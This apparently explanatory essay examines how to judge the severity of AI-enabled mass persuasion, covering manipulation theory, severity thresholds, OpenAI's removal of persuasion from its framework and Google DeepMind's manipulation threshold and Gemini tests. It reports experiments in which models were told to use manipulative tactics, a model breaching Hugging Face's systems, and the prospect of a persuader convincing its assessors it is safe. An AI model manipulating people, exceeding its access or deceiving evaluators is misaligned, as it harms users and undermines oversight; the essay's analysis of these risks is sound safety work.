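# How to judge the severity of AI-enabled mass persuasion

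## What makes persuasion a harm, and what severity measures

AI-enabled mass persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Advertisers, political parties and governments did this long before AI. Chatbots add conversation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, describes three differences from older media: a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, it can move someone in small steps over a long exchange, and no human reviews most of what it writes.

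Much persuasion does good. Doctors talk patients out of smoking, health ministries persuade millions of people to get vaccinated, and some people pay tutors and weight-loss coaches to persuade them. So neither reaching a large audience nor changing people's minds is a harm in itself. Anyone who calls a case of AI persuasion serious or catastrophic has to identify a harm, either in how the influence worked on people or in what resulted from it, and then say how much of that harm there was.

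### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by giving them reasons or appeals that they can inspect and reject. Suppose Ana wants her housemate Ben to clean the house. She can tell him that the kitchen smells, that friends are coming on Saturday, and that she cleaned last time. Ben can check all of this and still refuse.

Ana could instead tell Ben that his mother is about to visit, when she isn't. Ben would then make a sensible decision based on a false premise. The lie is an example from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Lying is one way to manipulate Ben, but Ana could also exploit his guilt in ways he doesn't notice. If she threatened to change the locks unless the house was clean by six, that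 would be coercion, because Ben would understand exactly what was going on but have no acceptable alternative.

On this account, persuasion and coercion are both done openly, while manipulation is hidden. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives nagging and peer pressure as counterexamples. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. Some theories define manipulation as trickery, some as pressure short of coercion, and some as any influence that bypasses reason, but no definition is generally accepted. To judge a chatbot, it may be enough to ask whether people knew that something was trying to influence them, and how, and whether they could realistically say no.

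Definitions of persuasion also vary. El-Sayed and colleagues use the word to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. The narrower definition, which excludes manipulation, is more useful for judging harm, though real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames clients about their bodies.

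### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

If the fitness coach's shaming works and the client gets healthier, has the coach done any harm? The same question comes up throughout this subject.

El-Sayed and colleagues answer by separating two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's power to decide for themselves, whatever follows from it. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or act, such as an injury, lost money or a corrupted election. Manipulation always involves process harm, in their view, and may or may not lead to outcome harm. Honest persuasion involves no process harm but can still end badly, because people reason from incomplete information. Imagine one judge who counts only process harm and another who counts only outcome harm:

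| | Nobody ends up worse off | Somebody ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reasons | Sound diet advice improves someone's health. Neither judge objects. | Sound diet advice ends in an eating disorder. Only the outcome judge objects. |
| Manipulation | A coach shames a client into getting fit. Only the process judge objects. | A chatbot manipulates someone into an act of violence. Both judges object. |

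The disagreement between judging persuasion by its outcome and judging it by its process grows with scale. Suppose a chatbot tries to guilt-trip a million users and none of them change their minds. Someone who judges by outcome would find no harm, while someone who judges by process may find a million small wrongs, depending on whether failed attempts count.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, shows that the two counts can differ in practice. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided cards, and rated their view again. The researchers always gave the model a covert goal. In one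 version, they also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they instructed it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they did not. The two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy, and both did better than the cards on three of four measures. On other topics, the manipulative version strengthened more people's views about investments and reversed more people's views about supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt seem to have backfired, as they were associated with less change of mind, while disparaging an outside group was associated with more. These are correlations, and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

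So an outcome judge would rate the two versions as roughly equal on policy, while a process judge would rate one more than three times as bad as the other. But Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically let participants be harmed, so they used a changed rating, or a small commitment such as a signature or part of a bonus payment, as a stand-in for outcome harm. As the vaccination drive shows, such changes are not in themselves harm. The study did establish that the rate of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to persuasive success.

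Few philosophers defend judging persuasion by its outcomes alone. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into holding firm. Most people would say that the friend did right on balance, but that an honest way of helping would have been better, had there been one. That preference is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only when it hurts someone. Judging persuasion by its process alone also has critics. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs to give some evidence of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since so much of it merely makes social life easier.

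Judging methods as well as outcomes is also practical, because outcomes depend heavily on the user. Urging people to track calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. A developer can't know in advance who will use its model, but it can check before release whether the model uses lies or shame. Lawmakers have mostly focused on outcomes instead, and the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Neither measure can replace the other, so a rating of "severe" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is based on methods or outcomes.

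### Seven criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) offers a starting point for judging how severe a harm is. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Its taxonomy lists four marks of the extreme risks that developers' safety frameworks exist to handle: the AI adds to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the damage is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to that damage, and the damage is fast or irreversible. These criteria fit a biological weapon well, but persuasion needs a finer list because its damage depends on how it affects people's thinking and what they then choose to do.

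1. *Number of people reached.* This means people who actually met the message or had the conversation, which is usually far fewer than the people who could have.
2. *Depth of change per person.* Moving from 60 to 64 on a 100-point scale is a different event from switching sides, and both are a long way from cutting off one's family.
3. *How long it lasts.* A shift that fades within a week matters a great deal if the vote is on Thursday, and hardly at all if it is next year.
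4. *What is at stake in the resulting acts.* One person changes their brand of toothpaste. Another stops chemotherapy.
5. *Whether people knew and could refuse.* This is where process harm enters.
6. *Whether anyone can reverse it.* A bank can sometimes refund a payment. Courts occasionally order a new election. Nobody can undo a death.
7. *The counterfactual effect.* This is the change that AI causes beyond what the persuasion already available would have caused.

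The vaccination drive scores high on reach and stakes, and its effects last for years. It does not count as a harm, because the acts it leads to are good for people, and because they knew who was talking to them and could decline.

The counterfactual effect is the hardest of the seven to determine, because one has to choose what to compare with. The Forum says a developer can compare every model with the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, or compare each new model with whatever is already available, including rival models. A fixed date keeps the standard stable, but a developer that sticks to it may fall behind less careful competitors. A moving comparison can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the rule forbids any model that is more than 3 points more persuasive than those already on the market, and five models in a row each add 2 points. All five pass, and the public now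 faces models 10 points more persuasive than before.

### Multiplying it out

The obvious way to combine the criteria is a product:

$$\text{expected harm} = (\text{people exposed} \times \text{share moved} \times \text{harm per person moved}) - \text{baseline}$$

The baseline is the harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose a chatbot recommends a bad investment to 2 million people, 1% of them buy it, and each buyer loses $500, for a total of $10 million. If the seller's ordinary advertisements would have cost people $7 million, the AI is responsible for the other $3 million. This calculation is about right for scams, bad health advice and most consumer harms, and it shows that a tiny effect on each person can add up to a large total. The harm per person can include duration and reversibility, but the calculation leaves out process harm unless someone puts a price on it.

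The product goes wrong when the harm per person moved is not a fixed quantity. Take an election with 10 million voters, in which chatbots reach 5 million and persuade 0.2% of them to switch from candidate A to candidate B. That is 10,000 people. Since each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, the gap between the candidates moves by 20,000. If A was ahead by 30,000 votes, A still wins, and the campaign has changed nothing about who governs. If A was ahead by 15,000, B wins by 5,000. Exposure and share moved are identical in the two cases, but in one the harm per switched voter is close to zero and in the other it is a ten-thousandth of a change of government. A forecaster can patch this by estimating the chance that the race will be close enough, but then the closeness of the race is doing most of the work and the persuasiveness of the chatbot rather little. (Whether a different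 winner is a harm at all depends on how the voters came to switch. Honest arguments change election results too.)

The formula also fails when the person persuaded has power over others. Suppose a chatbot convinces one health minister to cancel an order for a vaccine, and 200 people die who would otherwise have lived. The number of people exposed is one, the share moved is 100%, and the harm to the person moved is zero, so the formula gives a severity of zero. Redefining the last term as the harm that the person goes on to cause gives the right answer of 200 deaths, but then the result depends on that term and not on the size of the audience. Persuading a single person can therefore be severe, even though a ranking by reach would put this case far below a petty scam with a million recipients.

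The minister example also shows that an average loses information. If the chatbot had only a 5% chance of success, the expected toll would be 10 deaths, the same as for a product that is certain to kill 10 people. Many people would treat these two prospects differently, and regulators often do too. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that limits on fatalities are more often set as several pairs of likelihood and severity than as a single expected value. This lets a regulator tolerate a small accident at one frequency and require a large one to be far rarer.

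### Three kinds of threshold

People who decide whether to release a model need a threshold set in advance, because they can't wait to measure the damage afterwards. Crossing it must lead to action, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release. Developers write their own definitions of the severe harm they mean to prevent, and their thresholds can be of three kinds.

An outcome threshold specifies results that nobody should accept. For persuasion, one might be that a foreign government uses the model to change the winner of a national election. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a process in which the developer lists the intolerable outcomes, writes scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause them, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" any of them. Such a threshold directly describes what people fear, and it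 doesn't go out of date with each new model. But "uniquely" sets a very high bar for persuasion, because human propagandists can already attempt nearly everything on the list. It is also difficult to prove that chatbots changed an election's result.

A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, such as moving the average opinion by more than 15 points in a ten-minute conversation. Developers can test for this before release, which is largely why, according to the Forum, capability thresholds are the most common kind. But capability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold set without regard to likelihood can be too strict, since the people who would misuse a model may have no access to it, or society may have built up defences. For persuasion, such a threshold can just as easily be too lax, because a mediocre persuader that talks to a billion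 people every day might do more damage than a brilliant one used only in a laboratory.

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a threshold might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a stolen national election by more than one in ten thousand. American aviation rules similarly require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The great advantage of risk thresholds is that the same units can cover persuasion, hacking and biological weapons, so nobody guards strictly against one while neglecting another. But the risk from persuasion is harder to estimate than the risk in aviation,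 which has long records and failures that engineers understand, because nobody has a comparable record of elections stolen by chatbots. A company that must stay under a threshold also has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting risk thresholds as a matter of principle, using them to work out where the capability thresholds should go, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This is sensible, but it requires a model of how capability leads to harm. For persuasion, someone would have to estimate how many deaths or stolen elections follow from a 15-point shift in an experiment. That difficulty may be part of why persuasion is missing from the areas on which the Forum saw developers converging in 2025, which were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous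 autonomous behaviour. Risk thresholds also suit one of the two judges better than the other because, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, they concern outcomes rather than processes. A developer could therefore meet a risk threshold with a model that manipulates everybody but has no lasting effect.

An older, cruder tool for judging the most extreme harms is the grid in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It sorts risks by scope, from a single person through a region and the whole world to all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Probability is a third variable. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a short-lived global tyranny is global and crushing. Grey and Segerie (2025) apply the grid to AI in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They class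 targeted misinformation as an individual or local harm, and the failure of democratic institutions under sustained AI disinformation as a catastrophic one. The technology may be identical in both cases, but a case's position on the grid depends on how many people it affects and whether their institutions keep functioning.

Definitions of "catastrophic" differ widely in scale. Grey and Segerie reserve the term for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but from which humanity could still recover. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, applies it to any event that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. If a persuasion campaign led 2,000 people to die by refusing a life-saving treatment, the register would class it as catastrophic, while Grey and Segerie's grid would class it as a local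 harm.

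## OpenAI's four-level persuasion scale and its removal

OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set capability thresholds for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, for autonomous behaviour and for persuasion. Around that time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Persuasion was also not among the risks on which developers were converging that year.

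### The four levels

The scale rests on the idea that strong persuasion is rare because it takes human effort, such as a long doorstep conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI argued that once a model can match a given standard of human persuasion, everything up to that standard becomes almost free to produce.

Suppose a campaign pays canvassers $20 an hour, and each holds four conversations an hour. A million conversations cost $5 million. If a chatbot is exactly as persuasive as a canvasser and costs one cent per conversation, the same million cost $10,000. A group with $10,000, which could once pay for only 2,000 conversations, can now pay for a million.

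OpenAI therefore defined the first three levels by the kind of human persuasion that a model could match, and attached a rule to each level:

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the line | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Persuade as well as typical human content, such as a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a random person | It would help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote drives and ordinary scams, like a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce | OpenAI may release it |
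| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | OpenAI may not develop it further |

The rules applied to a model's rating after OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI could still release a model that scored high in testing if safeguards such as refusals and filters lowered its rating to medium.

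The medium level is the most surprising, because OpenAI was willing to release a model that it expected to significantly help scammers. Attention limits the damage from such a model, because even a cheap chatbot that can offer a million conversations still needs people who want to have them.

The high level is vague because a "country-wide change agent" might be someone like Gandhi, a popular party leader or a television host with a large following, and these people differ enormously in how much they change and how. The critical level has a similar problem with "natural interest". Giving a stranger $5 and signing over a house are both against a person's interest in some sense, but signing over a house does the person far more harm. The definition covers how many people the model could persuade but not how much they would give up. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine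 them.

### Testing models against the scale

OpenAI applied the scale to GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The company set its cut-offs in advance, then measured whether the model's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's opinions on political topics. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, rated persuasion "borderline medium" and the other three categories low. Within persuasion, text barely reached medium and voice was low. Overall, the model's text was no more persuasive than articles by professional writers, although it did better in three of twelve comparisons.

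For later models, OpenAI relied heavily on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. OpenAI took opinions from the forum, had its models write replies, and asked human raters to score the persuasiveness of these replies and of real users' replies. The percentile it reported is the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored at about the 38th percentile. By early 2025, according to the system card for o3-mini, OpenAI's newer models scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, and the company treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman. OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion.

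These percentiles are weak evidence of whether a model is close to the high level, because they measure its rank, which can rise steeply while its effect hardly changes. Suppose a typical reply on the forum changes the minds of 3 readers in 100, and the best replies change 4. A model that goes from typical to best would climb from the 50th percentile to nearly the 100th, but would persuade only one more reader in 100.

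The comparison group is also wrong for the purpose. Most forum users are anonymous amateurs writing a single reply. Someone who changes a country has a reputation, an organisation, access to the press and years in which to repeat the message, and would not necessarily write an outstanding Reddit comment. Moreover, the raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed, so the test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, let alone their vote. (Researchers at the University of Zurich separately posted AI replies on the forum itself, without telling its users.)

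The scale also had no level between "typical human-written content" and a national leader, which is the range the models were in. A model that writes better than 85% of forum users is above the first but may be far below the second. A model could have improved for years without leaving medium, and a medium rating didn't require OpenAI to do anything.

### Why persuasion was removed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, abolished the low and medium levels on the ground that they had played no practical role. It also introduced five criteria for the risks that the company tracks most closely:

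1. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability.
3. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or for that cost with the tools of about 2021.
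5. The harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". People feel it immediately, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

The list includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and in the same sentence referred to its definition of severe harm. But it did not go through the criteria one by one, so readers have to work out which ones persuasion does not meet.

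A lack of novelty alone can't explain the removal. The fourth criterion counts a harm as new if AI makes it much cheaper, and the 2023 scale was built around persuasion at near-zero cost. A higher bar for severity doesn't explain much either. The 2023 framework already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". The second version changed "many" to "thousands" and kept the dollar figure. OpenAI had therefore included persuasion under a very similar definition, citing elections and democracy rather than deaths or financial damage. Either persuasion never fitted the definition, or OpenAI had changed its mind about how much damage persuasion could do.

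OpenAI now relies on rules and monitoring instead of thresholds. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, forbids using them to manipulate political views. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, also lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations to find and stop influence operations. The company also supports technical standards and state laws for identifying where a piece of media came from. These measures can stop a propagandist whom OpenAI catches using its products, but none of them sets a test result at which OpenAI would hold back a model for being too persuasive.

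### Changes in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to persuasion in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. This category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

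For the other three risks, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. It gives neither tiers nor estimates for manipulation, and describes its approach as "exploratory". It also says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Manipulation is a risk category again, but it has no threshold. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

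Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By mid-August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed to be nearing the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for monitoring, alignment and security but doesn't mention persuasion. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed an updated Model Spec in late October, but no new Preparedness Framework between early October and 9 November.

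The same episode shows what a threshold can do. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and imposed its strictest security on work involving Astra. *Path to Astra* explains that by September OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the critical level for cyberattacks and therefore needed stronger safeguards. No persuasion test result could trigger a response like this under the current framework, because it has no persuasion threshold.

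### Was OpenAI right to remove it?

The best argument for removing the scale is that persuasion does damage slowly and through many people, which leaves time to respond. A released virus, by contrast, spreads whatever its maker does next. If OpenAI discovers an influence operation in its third month, it can close the accounts, journalists can expose the campaign, and voters can hear the other side. OpenAI argues that many of the problems need remedies across society, and indeed no single developer can protect an election from every other company's chatbots.

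Persuasion is also hard to evaluate before release, according to an AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article in *Fortune*. The researcher considered persuasion more amorphous and ambivalent than weapons or hacking, and thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. The same skill can also do good. Goldman and Kahn note that researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A strict capability threshold might block a model for being good at this.

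Several critics told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. OpenAI's percentiles had been rising, which fits her concern, although the ratings had not reached "high". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, objected that the decision ignores context, since persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or to people living under authoritarian governments. Her objection is to counting harm in thousands, because OpenAI's definition would not cover a chatbot talking one child into suicide.

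The most detailed reply came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz accepts that Medium-level persuasion belongs outside the framework, and that it makes some sense to exclude a harm that people can fix once it has started. But he criticizes OpenAI for treating persuasion as "mundane and reversible" and doubts that it will stay that way. People will correct a harm only if they want to, and a strong enough persuader could remove that wish.

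If a chatbot convinced most of a country's voters that its critics were liars paid by a rival company, parliament could still restrict it in theory, so the harm would not be strictly irremediable. But the voters would punish any member who tried. Mowshowitz thinks this problem begins well below the critical level. At the critical level, he adds, a model could presumably persuade its assessors that it was not critical. This possibility matters most to those who fear that an AI system could gain power by persuading people.

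His argument is a prediction about future models. The medium ratings are no evidence that such a model is near, but they don't refute him either, because he argues that developers should look for dangerous capabilities long before they arrive. OpenAI's position is hard to defend on this point. The 2025 framework has a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear weapons on that list, even though it says nobody can fully study that risk outside classified settings. If persuasion is too poorly understood for a threshold, that is a reason to put it on the research list, but OpenAI left it off both lists. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

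### Would a stolen election count?

Two US states have also defined catastrophic harm from AI by casualties and monetary damage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

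New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come either through such a weapon or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to redraft it along the lines of California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

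| | People | Money | Must the harm come about in a particular way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No, but it must be immediate or irremediable, among other criteria |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes: weapons, specified acts without oversight, or evading control |
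| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in money or property | Yes: weapons, or crimes without human intervention |

Now suppose a foreign government uses a chatbot to spread convincing lies in a national election. The lies persuade 60,000 people to switch from candidate A to candidate B. A would have won by 50,000 votes, but B wins by 70,000. There are no riots, and nobody is hurt.

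This is not a severe harm by OpenAI's definition, because nobody has died and the economy is intact. Suppose B then imposes tariffs that cost the country $300 billion over four years. That exceeds the dollar threshold, if we blame the chatbot for the tariffs. But the damage is gradual and the next government can repeal the tariffs, so the harm probably doesn't meet the fifth criterion.

The election doesn't count under SB 53 either, because a human government ran the campaign, lying to voters is not on the list of acts, and slower economic growth is not damage to property. Nor does it count under the original RAISE Act, since people directed the chatbot throughout. Even if the chatbot had planned the whole campaign by itself and broken electoral law, there would be no casualties and no billion-dollar loss of money or property to count.

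Deaths would only partly change the result. If 60 people died in riots after the vote, the toll would exceed California's death threshold, but the case still wouldn't meet the state's requirement about what the model did. The toll would also fall short of New York's original threshold of 100 and far short of OpenAI's thousands. A civil war with 5,000 dead would meet OpenAI's threshold. In each case, the violence is what counts, and the stolen election matters only as its cause.

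California's law can cover some persuasion because its definition of theft includes theft by false pretences. A chatbot that ran a scam without human oversight and took more than $1 billion from its victims might qualify, if a court treated the scam as a single incident. The law would not cover a chatbot that used deception to deprive the same people of their choice of government.

The example fits OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 much better. The framework's definition of harmful manipulation includes election interference, and its definition of systemic risk includes harms of California's size but is not limited to them. But since OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, it has not said how capable of stealing an election a model would have to be before the company would withhold it.

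## Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to Google's safety framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the addition in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as a new Critical Capability Level (CCL), the company's term for a capability threshold tied to severe harm. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches this level if it is manipulative enough for its interactions with people to "systematically and substantially" change what they believe and do in "identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

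Google could still release a model that reached the CCL, but it would first have to add safeguards and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body would then have to approve the safety case before a general release. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below each CCL, as a warning that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

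### The wording of the threshold

The CCL doesn't put numbers on "systematically and substantially." The natural reading is that a systematic effect appears reliably across many people and a substantial one is large for each person. A model that moves nearly everyone it talks to by two points out of 100 has a systematic but small effect. A second model might leave almost everyone unmoved but talk one person in 10,000 into joining a violent group. On a strict reading, neither model reaches the CCL, yet with 100 million users the second would produce 10,000 recruits.

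The level also requires a change in behaviour as well as belief. This is sensible, because moving a slider in a survey costs nothing.

The framework does not list the "identified high stakes contexts". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains only that the company focused on high-risk domains where its own experts judged severe harm most likely. Google DeepMind's later experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran the experiments, did not study mental health, companionship or romance, but say these contexts may also matter.

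The phrase about interactions limits the level to conversations with the model. If a government has a model write 50,000 fake social media posts, the people who read them never interact with the model, so the case seems to fall outside the definition. Akbulut and colleagues also leave out the use of AI to produce material for influence campaigns.

### Severe harm, and compared with what

A footnote defines "additional" harm as harm beyond a world without generative AI. This baseline is fixed, so it avoids risk creep. But when Google decides whether it may release a model that has reached the CCL, it can consider what other public models are able to do. According to the framework, if those models are similarly capable and poorly safeguarded, one more probably adds little risk. A model might therefore count as dangerous under the fixed baseline but still be acceptable to release because similar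 models are already available.

"Expected" harm combines probability with size, so a small chance of a huge harm could be enough to meet the threshold. Applying the threshold therefore requires estimates of both. Google describes trying to estimate them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, using case studies and expert surveys, and calls the estimates highly uncertain. It describes no similar attempt for manipulation.

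The framework also leaves "severe" undefined, giving no threshold in deaths or money. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, leaves it to society to decide what counts as severe harm. There is a good case for this, since a company has no special authority to decide how much damage a country should tolerate. But society has not yet done so, and in the meantime Google's staff have to decide whether each model crosses the line.

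The vagueness has one advantage over OpenAI's definition, which is based on casualties and economic damage and so excludes a bloodless stolen election. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro lists "democratic degradation" among the harms that manipulation can cause. A stolen election could so count as severe under Google's framework, although the text doesn't commit the company to treating it that way.

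### Why Google recommends only moderate security

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Google grades protection against such theft on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. In 2025 Google recommended level 2 for models that reach the manipulation CCL, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

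Google argues against a security level above 2 because harm from manipulation develops more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons weigh against security measures that would hinder innovation. Google also recommended level 2 for CBRN weapons, arguing that the groups a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it, so the level does not rank threats by severity.

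The argument from slow harm resembles the best defence of OpenAI's decision, but it is weaker when applied to theft. Google can notice a propagandist who uses Gemini through an ordinary account and close the account. It can do neither if the propagandist has a stolen copy, so journalists, social media companies and sceptical voters have to respond to the propaganda without Google's help.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) raised the recommended security level for all three kinds of misuse (manipulation, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons) to "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and against well-funded groups that don't work for a state. It kept the wording of the manipulation level and its "exploratory" label, which means that Google may change the level substantially as research develops. The rules on safeguards and approval still apply to a model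 that reaches the manipulation level.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google set one for CBRN weapons and one for models that can evade basic human oversight. It set none for manipulation, though it may add more levels later. This leaves a gap, because much of the harm from persuasion is likely to be moderate. Suppose a model could run investment scams that cost the public $200 million, or swing one city's mayoral election, but do nothing worse. If Google judged these harms significant but not severe, the framework would require no special safeguards against them, although the company's other policies might.

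### Testing Gemini 3 Pro

Google first reported a test against the new CCL in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 421 discussed an assigned topic with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. All participants rated their opinion before and after. To measure behaviour, the researchers asked whether participants would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

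Google reported the results as odds ratios. If 20% of the people who read flashcards switched sides, their odds of switching would be 1 to 4. If a third of the people who used the chatbot switched, their odds would be 1 to 2, and the odds ratio would be 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups switched at the same rate.

Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL and was not near the alert threshold. The report doesn't specify what result would have reached that threshold, so outsiders can't check how far below it the model was.

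Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) criticise the comparison between the two models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI. The average odds of a change of belief roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but the margins of error were so wide that the increase was not statistically significant. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model was more persuasive and the comparison was too small to establish it.

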